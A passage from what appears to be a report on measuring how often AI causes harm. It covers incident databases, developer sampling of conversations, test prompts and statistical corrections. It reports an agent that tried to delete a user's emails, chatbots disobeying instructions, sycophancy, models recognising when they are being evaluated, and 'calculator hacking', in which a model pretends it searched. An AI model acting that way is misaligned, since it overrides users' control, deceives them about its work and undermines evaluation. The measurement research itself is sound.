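Along with its figures, the Observatory called on governments to create emergency powers to temporarily restrict AI services after a severe incident, and on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious cases. Disclosure could reveal incidents that users never noticed or posted about. Calculating a rate of incidents would also require the companies to publish how many sessions their agents ran.

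## How AI incident trackers choose what to record

Unlike the Observatory, most public databases of AI incidents depend on the press. Each has its own rules for turning an article into an entry, and those rules determine what one "incident" in its total represents.

### Submissions and editors at the AI Incident Database

American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents to a federal regulator, but AI companies have no comparable general duty. Mengesha and colleagues note that the European Union and California now require some of them to report serious incidents, but neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) therefore relies on events that reached the popular or research press. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents" rather than all incidents known to have happened.

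The first collection came from a keyword search. A research assistant started with links that two other people had assembled, took search terms from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. At first, the database therefore depended on search terms and ranking, just as the social media samples did.

Contributors now send in most of the material. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named people, an average of about 40 each. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. They found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts and machine translation to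 look for more. What a small group of people reads therefore considerably affects what the database contains.

Editors then apply five tests, which Atherton and McGregor set out in their guide:

1. The source describes a specific event, not a general risk or trend.
2. It identifies an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown.
3. The AI contributed to the harm, which would probably not have happened in much the same way without it.
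4. Someone or something suffered harm, or nearly did.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

The minister's clip would qualify as an incident, since one of the guide's examples is a false AI-generated video of a candidate that prompts an official complaint. Editors would normally exclude a failed benchmark test, a chatbot outage or an obvious parody with an AI label.

The database stores each accepted source as a report and attaches it to a numbered ID for the incident it describes. The 962 incidents had 4,743 reports, between 1 and 58 each. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice usually becomes another report under the same ID, which prevents the most obvious double counting. But incidents vary in scope. Editors may record a coordinated campaign as one incident and also give a separate ID to an episode within it, if that episode has its own date, victim or consequence. A network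 that makes 200 fake videos could therefore count as one incident or several.

### The OECD's automatic pipeline

No editor reads submissions for the OECD monitor. Its raw material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD, the pipeline then works as follows:

1. It retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition.
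2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and codes details such as the type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
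5. The system finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The OECD says in one passage that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, but in another it gives a daily average of 30. It reports no error rate for the classification. If the models wrongly accepted even 1% of the events that were not incidents or hazards, they would create about 10 false entries a day, which would be a third of the output if the daily total is 30 and all of it if the total is 10.

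The pipeline adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Many stories return to the news months later, when a victim sues or a trial begins. The final merging step should catch some repeats, but Mengesha and colleagues still had to remove duplicates from their search results on chatbots and self-harm.

The OECD adopted its current method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and is still reclassifying earlier entries. Until it finishes, any trend line that crosses that date mixes two methods.

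### A language model rereads the same incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU's AI Act. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so its charts reflect the AIID's selection, and a trend that appears in both comes from the same data.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of the classification. Two reviewers separately classified ten incidents, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. They then resolved their disagreements, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed answers.

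The reviewers often disagreed with each other before that discussion. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. With the original instructions, several models matched or exceeded this human agreement on severity, cause and domain, although human agreement on severity was low. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict.

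The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the disagreements and suggest clarifications. After the team added five of these to the instructions, the same model equalled or exceeded human agreement on all five classifications. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted the changes, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on other incidents. MIT plans a larger study that will check the results on a separate set of incidents.

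Ten cases are too few to measure a model's accuracy well. If a model chooses the right domain for seven of them, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Even perfect labels would not show how common each kind of harm is, because a classifier can only label incidents that someone submitted.

### Controversies and political deepfakes

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open resource. Its scope is wider than the AIID's. It can include simple automated systems, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing among the repository's concerns. In September 2024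 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues.

Anyone can propose an entry to AIAAIC through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. AIAAIC reviews each proposal and asks for links to trusted news, research or investigations. It is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public". Under this definition, a harm that stays private is not an incident.

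The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers a much narrower subject. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe its method in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. They use snowball sampling, starting with news about prominent deepfakes and following the links to other articles and posts. They began in June 2023 with English-language material, mainly from the United States, and left out audio at first. An entry need not have caused harm, and the database includes satire and "cheapfakes" made with simple editing tools.

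Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, extracted 232 images and 173 videos, all verified as real or fake by outside sources, from the database. Most of the images and 46% of the videos came from X. Of the videos, 30.6% dated from 2024, compared with 18.5% from 2018 to 2020 combined. The researchers attribute this difference to better and more accessible AI tools. That is plausible, but the collection method would also favour recent years, because the team had to find anything from before June 2023 in retrospect, and some older posts had probably disappeared.

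### What news coverage favours

Widely covered events have more chances to enter a database. Let q be the chance that any one article leads to an entry, and k the number of articles about the event. If the chances are independent, then:

chance that the event enters = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that one outlet's coverage gets an event into the database, is 5%, an event covered by ten outlets has a 40% chance of entering, and one covered by forty has an 87% chance. In practice the chances are not independent, since outlets copy one another and the same contributor may see several versions of a story, but heavily covered events are still more likely to enter. Snowball sampling has a similar effect because more links lead to a famous fake.

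Richards and colleagues argue that the press tends to report surprising or controversial incidents, and those that affect some groups more than others. They add that contributors submit only a very small fraction of what the media report, almost all of it in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that, when children are harmed, journalists can report a lawsuit or an alarming conversation, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single dated event.

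These preferences make the database's percentages hard to interpret. Large technology companies built or operated the system in 35% of the 962 incidents, and Tesla crashes accounted for 41 entries. Such figures could mean these companies cause more harm, have more users or attract more reporters. Editors' interests also matter. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. Richards and colleagues suspect sampling bias because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

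The number of reports under an incident does not measure how much attention it received. One prolific submitter told the researchers they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

Press interest also shifts between subjects. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a study on the database's own blog, the students Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the database's articles by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Robot stories then declined sharply, while reports on self-driving cars kept growing and more articles dealt with social effects such as predictive policing. Generative AI became prominent in 2023. The students interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus. They may be right, but they had only the articles in the database, so they could not separate journalists'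 choices from contributors' choices or from a real fall in robot accidents. They attribute a drop in reports in 2022 to limited data collection, not to a fall in incidents.

### Nearly 700 cases, one incident

In late March 2026, news outlets reported that the Observatory's researchers had found nearly 700 cases of AI systems misbehaving. The monitor recorded this coverage as a single incident, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry lists fifteen articles, seven of them in Greek. All fifteen were about the same study, but the classifier labelled fourteen as describing an incident and one as a hazard, because it found no report of direct harm in that article. The entry took the majority label.

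In August the monitor logged the project's July figures, which covered over 300 cases, as another single incident, so about 1,000 cases became two entries. The monitor also classified the harm differently, as economic or property damage in March and as psychological harm and harm to the public interest in August, although both entries report counts of similar behaviour.

The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", which is loose enough for one entry to cover a single crash or several hundred unrelated cases, so the pipeline did not clearly break its own rules. Under the AIID's guide, editors would classify a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue", the category for concerns without a qualifying event. If a study identifies individual cases, editors could give each one its own ID.

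At least one event seems to appear in more than one tracker. In AIID Incident 1542, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI alignment director in February 2026. This is probably the event behind the 112 posts that the Observatory merged into one incident. If so, the AIID and the Observatory each count it once, and it is also among the cases behind the OECD's March entry.

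AIID entries also vary in size. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned by mistake, while Incident 1503 covers a system that skipped or misannounced graduates' names at one college ceremony. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they searched the AIID for their study of chatbots and self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful cases rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, with two broad entries accounting for almost all of the increase. Three of the twelve 2025 entries described safety tests, which the current guide would normally exclude if nobody was harmed.

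### Why the totals cannot be ranked or added

The AIID added 148 incident IDs from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At its stated rate of 10 to 30 a day, the OECD monitor would have added between 920 and 2,760 incidents and hazards in the same period. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July alone. The three totals count different things, so the AIID's smaller total does not show that it found the least harm.

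The figure of 148 is the number of records editors created, and many of those records describe older events. Of the first 122 records in the batch, only 41 have an incident date within those three months, and one is dated January 2020. Some notable events from late July missed the cutoff and were left for the next roundup.

The batch also reflects what the editors chose to research. After reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and then worked backwards through earlier coverage. At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political influence category. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency. Media outside Kosovo had given these cases little or no attention, so the search made the database more complete. It also made comparisons between countries less fair, because a similar search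 elsewhere might well have produced another cluster.

The mix of cases differs from the Observatory's in the way their sources would suggest. Scams, political manipulation and sexual images account for 64 of the 148 records, while AI agents and cybersecurity account for 11. Neither mix shows whether misuse or failure is more common.

Adding the totals from different incident databases would count some events two or three times. If one database holds 100 incidents, another holds 300, and 60 appear in both, the sum is 400 but only 340 incidents are distinct. Finding those 60 requires matching the records event by event. Statisticians can then use the overlap to help estimate how many incidents both databases missed.

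Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, combined 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to study how organisations respond to incidents. That is a reasonable use of the material, but the number of distinct incidents must be lower than 9,705. The OECD's entries supplied 64% of the labels that the researchers assigned, so pooled percentages would mostly describe that database. The researchers avoid this problem by reporting the shares for each database separately.

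### Built for precedent

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) can fairly say that they never set out to measure prevalence. They took aviation as a model because, according to the database, decades of safety improvements have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. They also modelled it on a public list of software vulnerabilities that gives each flaw a standard identifier, according to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that sponsored the database.

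Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* gives the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer would search for "translate" and find a case in which software turned "good morning" into "attack them" and police arrested the user. That case is a good reason to test the feature more carefully, however rare the error is. A preference for novel events does little harm for this purpose, because a developer learns less from the thousandth identical scam than from the first example of a new failure.

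Richards and colleagues doubt that the database serves even this purpose well. Aviation has specialist investigators, but the AIID relies on press articles, which seldom contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. The AIID has tried to get that detail from the companies involved, but 97% of the reports it had tagged as official responses did not meet its own definition. Richards and colleagues find the database more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react. Gaps in coverage also affect people who search for precedents, since a risk officer who finds no relevant case may wrongly assume that a feature is safe.

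The defence is weaker for some other trackers. Walker and colleagues hope their database will help reveal how prevalent political deepfakes are, and MIT presents its tracker as a way for policymakers to follow trends, so readers who use these sources to measure harm have some encouragement from their creators. Atherton and McGregor are more cautious, advising researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator.

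Mengesha and colleagues also argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound. This works for common harms such as chatbot-related self-harm, where the 77 raw OECD entries are far below the team's estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. It can fail for rare events that attract heavy coverage, because five deaths with four entries each would appear as 20. A lower bound so far below the likely total is also of little help, and the team acknowledges that at current reporting levels it usually has a limited effect on their results.

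None of the five trackers has a denominator that would turn its count into a rate of harm:

| Tracker and source | Admission rule | Unit | Denominator | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: submissions, mainly news articles | Specific event, with AI contributing to harm or near harm | Incident ID, from one person's case to a whole campaign | None | Towards dramatic events, English-language coverage and editors' research interests; misses private and gradual harm |
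| OECD monitor: Event Registry news | Language models judge that AI led to harm or plausibly could | Cluster of news articles | None for harm; about 1,000 AI-related news events a day | Too high when a story returns after four days; too low when one story covers many cases |
| MIT tracker: AIID reports | None of its own | AIID incident | AIID incidents, for the share in each category | Same as the AIID, with added classification errors |
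| AIAAIC: submissions with links to news or research | Review by AIAAIC; public event involving AI, algorithms or automation | Incident or issue | None | Towards public controversies; wider scope raises the total |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database: prominent news cases and linked posts | Politically important fake or edited image or video; no harm required | Deepfake incident | None | Towards well-known American figures and widely shared fakes |

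## How evaluation and safety teams sample AI use

AI developers have a denominator that incident trackers and the Loss of Control Observatory lack: the total number of conversations. Every conversation with ChatGPT or Claude passes through its developer's servers, so staff can sample conversations at random and estimate the share that show a given harm. Outside researchers rarely have that access. They can write test prompts and count how often a model fails, as developers also do, or study what users share publicly. All three methods produce percentages, but only a random sample of conversations directly estimates how often something happens in use.

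### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Their main sample was 1.5 million randomly chosen consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy they used Clio, a tool that Anthropic researchers had introduced in 2024. The analysis had four steps:

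1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk.
3. The same model wrote a short description of the behaviour in each relevant conversation.
4. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

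The most common severe risk was "reality distortion", such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. In 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), evidence showed that the user had actually come to believe something false.

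That interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifier. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, since a moderate case rated as severe would pass. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those ratings would be wrong. Screening errors lower the estimate, because the first step kept only almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

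The screening also limits what the study can show about misuse. The first step would exclude someone who openly asked for help faking a minister's speech, so the rates cover harm to users but not harm users do to others.

Sharma and colleagues had to use a different sample to study trends, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. They took over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025. But users chose which conversations to rate, and their reasons may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 personal conversations and 9,000 in which Claude made a basic mistake. If better models cut the second number to 4,000, the personal share doubles from 10% to 20%, even though users had no more personal conversations than before. The researchers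 raise this possibility and several others, and do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

A newer study shows how much a rate depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations sought personal guidance. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or agreement, in 9% of these guidance conversations. The share was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. Across the whole sample, sycophantic guidance appeared in only about 0.5% of conversations (9% of 6%).

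### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI reports some of its rates by user as well as by message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

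The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding the rows together would overstate the share of users in any kind of trouble, because some people appear in more than one row.

Small percentages of a very large service still represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the rates to 800 million weekly users and arrived at 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, a rate of 0.1% also means 1.2 million people:

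1,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,200,000

The multiplication carries over any error in the rate. If the true rate were 0.05%, the number would be 600,000.

As with the Observatory's scorer, a tiny false-positive rate matters when genuine cases are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.035% of users, those errors would account for half of the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially, but gives no sample size, margin of error or precision for them, so readers cannot tell how far off they might be.

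### When a sample contains no cases

Sometimes a team searches a large random sample and finds nothing. This does not mean that the true rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no case is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that happens when np is about 3:

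upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of a million conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 cases daily.

The rule assumes that the classifier detects every case in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 per million. Sharma and colleagues, for example, searched 1.5 million conversations and found none in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement from Claude that conflicted with the user's own values, which gives an upper limit of 2 per million. But their method could detect this harm only if the user expressed recognition of it in the same conversation, which someone who regrets a decision months later is unlikely to do. The limit therefore applies only to visible cases and provides very little information about how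 common the harm is.

Teams looking for unknown problems need more than one case to notice a pattern. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) assumed that its audit would recognise any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection threshold of roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. The simple rule for seeing a single case would have given 0.0004%.

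Neither approach is likely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million. This is one reason evaluators write prompts to provoke failures.

### Test prompts compared with real traffic

An evaluator who runs 1,000 prompts knows the denominator exactly. If the model fails on 170, the failure rate is 17%, and the evaluator can run the same prompts on another model to compare the two. But the 17% describes those prompts. The rate in use also depends on how often people write such prompts, and on how the model responds to all the others:

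rate in use = (share of hard prompts × failure rate on them) + (share of other prompts × failure rate on them)

If 0.1% of real prompts are as hard as the test's, and the model fails on one in 100,000 of the rest, its failure rate in real use is about 0.018%, nearly a thousand times lower than the test result.

Williams and colleagues allow a direct comparison. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT traffic, where another model graded the last response in each sampled conversation. These are the figures for GPT-5.4, with the last column calculated from the other two:

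| Type of prohibited content | Failures on test prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Test rate ÷ rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

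No single factor would convert the test results into rates in real use, because even the ranking of categories differs. GPT-5.4 failed the violence test two and a half times as often as the sexual content test, but in real conversations it produced prohibited sexual content eight times as often as prohibited violence. It passed every test on non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes that involve no direct physical violence), but in real conversations it still gave such help about once in every 9,000 responses.

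The challenging prompts also did not reliably predict whether the rate of failures in use would rise or fall. Across three model updates and nine types of content, they predicted the direction of change correctly in 16 of 27 cases. Among the 13 cases in which the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right in seven, about as often as chance. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the violent wrongdoing test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while failures in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

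Tests and real traffic agreed more closely in OpenAI's work on users in distress, at least on the direction of change. According to OpenAI, an update to GPT-5 reduced the failure rate on its test of emotional reliance from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, compared with an estimated drop of about 80% in traffic. On suicide and self-harm, the failure rate on the test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, compared with an estimated 65% in traffic. OpenAI did not publish the traffic failure rates behind these estimates, so readers can't tell how common the failures were.

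A model may also respond differently when the prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary conversations. For each type of traditional test, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. In safety tests, between 1.2% and 26.8% of the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. This does not prove that its behaviour changed, but if a test makes a model more careful, the results would understate failures.

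Some researchers combine a test with a random sample. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove the last response and have the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts the failures. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the failure rate can be used to forecast the rate after release. This method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 larger cases.

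Its estimates of the rate itself were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they were not significantly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They suspect the main difference was the separate software they used to generate the responses, which they have since fixed.

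### Three years of one forum

Researchers without access to traffic can look at what users say about a product. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit between 1 December 2022 and 30 November 2025. The study did not select posts by keyword, which avoids the bias that arises when harmful and harmless posts use different words. It excluded deleted posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. The final sample had 137,154 posts from 89,346 users.

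A program searched the posts for recurring features without a preset list of topics. The researchers removed features that were too general or off-topic, had a language model label each post, and tracked the share of posts with each feature over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about emotional attachment to it both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

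Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Dai and colleagues call them a "highly-imperfect proxy" for all ChatGPT users. A post also shows only that someone found a subject worth posting about. Posts about programming became less common during the three years, and the researchers suggest this was because using ChatGPT for programming had become routine. The share of posts about a use can therefore fall while the use itself grows.

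The difference between what people posted about AI and how they used it was greatest after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o. That week, 1,332 posts complained about the change, and at least 406 (30.5%) involved therapy, companionship or a similar attachment. Dai and colleagues contrast this with an OpenAI study in which 1.9% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues. They see the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected people.

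That is a reasonable interpretation, but the 30.5% is a share of complaints in one unusual week. Over all three years, about 3.5% of the forum's posts concerned therapy or companionship, much closer to the share of messages. People who had lost a companion had a stronger reason to post than people whose spreadsheets still worked. Both sources are needed because the forum shows what mattered intensely to some users, while usage data show how common it was.

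The researchers also designed a monitoring system called PuLSE, which raises an alert when a subject becomes significantly more common. Applied to the old posts, it would have flagged the growth in therapy posts on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. This is promising for a free source of data, but the team already knew what had happened when it chose which features to test. An early version of the therapy feature, based on posts from the forum's first 16 weeks, triggered no alert.

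### Chat logs that users share

Public collections of chatbot conversations are closer to real use than forum posts because they contain what people typed, but their users still differ from the general public. One widely used collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, holds a million conversations from 2023 gathered from a demonstration page and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses the 777,453 conversations in English and describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated early on. A rate of abuse calculated from this collection would partly measure how people behave when trying out a chatbot.

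WildChat, another collection, came from people who agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so they may have avoided private subjects. To test how much such differences matter, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private traffic.

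The estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Nearly all were within a factor of 11, so if the estimate was 10 failures per 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is too imprecise for a prevalence figure but good enough to separate common failures from very rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving agents and tools, such as lying about the result of a search. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

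In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, OpenAI's own recent conversations gave moderately better estimates than the public WildChat logs, with average errors of a factor of 1.75 and 2.44 respectively. An outside auditor could therefore learn something useful about ordinary chatbots from public logs. We don't know whether the same logs would work as well for other companies' models, because only OpenAI has published such a check against its own traffic.

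### What developer data leave out

A random sample represents only the conversations that could have entered it. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations through the programming interface that other companies build on, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also covers only individual plans. These exclusions are sensible, mostly for privacy reasons, but they create coverage error. For example, people may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. If the sample covers 70% of use and finds 10 failures per 100,000 responses, while the excluded 30% has 50 per 100,000, the true rate is 22 per 100,000.

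Each sample also covers only one company. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between chatbots, because the models behave differently and attract different users. No developer's sample includes models that people run on their own computers, which are an obvious choice for someone who wants to avoid monitoring.

Estimates also depend on when the sample is taken. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical type of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under the same model than between models. Changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this variation, but a single week in December is still a weak basis for a claim about a whole year.

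Even complete traffic data would show only what happened in a conversation, not what happened afterwards. The forger who faked the minister's announcement might ask a chatbot only for a short speech about hospital funding. That request would look harmless, and the chatbot company would not see the finished video or the voters who believed it. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to examining single conversations, so they could not follow the same person from one to the next.

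The companies that publish these rates have an interest in how they look. They decide what to measure, what counts as harmful, and whether to release the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Some of the published findings are unflattering. Sharma and colleagues reported that users gave more positive ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, and they released their classification instructions so that other companies could apply them. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and corrected two errors in their analysis, even though both corrections made their method look worse. These are good reasons to trust the two studies more than an unexplained percentage in a company announcement, but they provide no information about results that companies chose not to publish.

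## Which corrections work for which kind of sample

Most errors in hashtag samples, news-based trackers and evaluation data have a standard correction, but each correction needs information that the sample does not contain, such as the true size of a group or the error rate of a classifier. Whether a correction works depends mostly on whether anyone can obtain that information.

### Random samples of posts and accounts

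Random sampling avoids selection bias, so there is nothing to correct afterwards. If every post on a platform has the same chance of selection, the harmful share p of a sample of n posts estimates the platform's prevalence, with a 95% margin of error of about:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

To measure a prevalence of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a team needs about 9,500 posts. For a harm found in 0.01% of posts, the same relative precision requires about 960,000 posts, far more than people can review by hand.

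Twitter once made such sampling fairly easy. *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* tested four ways of finding American users over a month in autumn 2022: a free stream of 1% of all tweets, a search by country, a search by country and language, and separate searches of 9,541 small boxes on the map. After removing bots, organisations and inactive accounts, the researchers checked how well each sample could reproduce the American population. The 1% stream did best, followed by the boxes.

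Even the stream sampled tweets rather than people, so someone who tweeted once in the month had a 1% chance of appearing, while someone who tweeted 100 times had a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100). A forger who opened an account to post a single clip would therefore usually be absent. The selection was also not truly random, because Twitter picked the tweets that reached its servers during a fixed ten milliseconds of each second. Earlier research cited in the comparison found that people could exploit this to get their tweets into the sample.

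Researchers also used to generate random Twitter account numbers and keep those that belonged to real accounts, which gave heavy and light users the same chance of being sampled. Technical changes at Twitter ended that method, and the company closed its free data access in February 2023. Of the six platforms in the project that Amarasinghe and colleagues analysed, only LinkedIn supplied a random sample. Official research interfaces can also lack necessary details. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not use them for their deepfake audit because the interfaces leave out AI labels.

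In 2026, random sampling is therefore mainly an option for platforms and AI developers, who hold the full logs. Editors of a news-based tracker cannot use it to find incidents, because nobody has a complete list of incidents to sample from. But they can randomly sample their own entries to check how many are genuine and distinct.

### Reweighting groups by their true size

When a sample contains too much of one group, analysts can calculate the prevalence within each group and then combine the results in the right proportions:

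weighted prevalence = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂ + …

Here W is a group's share of the population and p is the prevalence within that group. In the deepfake audit, 32% of the 100 AI-keyword posts and 10.75% of the 400 topic-keyword posts were deepfakes, and pooling them gives 15%. If AI-keyword posts made up only 1% of all the posts that the keywords can reach, the figure would be:

0.01 × 32% + 0.99 × 10.75% = 11%

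If they made up 5%, it would be about 12%. The pooled figure is correct only if they made up 20%, their share of the annotated sample.

This removes the effect of oversampling AI keywords, but the 11% would still apply only to posts that match the keywords and rank highly in a search.

Survey researchers often reweight by age, sex and region. On social media they usually have to guess these details first. *Comparing Methods* used a program that inferred users' age and gender from their names, biographies and profile pictures. Reweighting assumes that people in the sample resemble other people of the same age, gender and region. This is implausible for a hashtag sample about AI misuse, because people who write "deepfake" in a caption probably differ from their peers in the behaviour the study measures.

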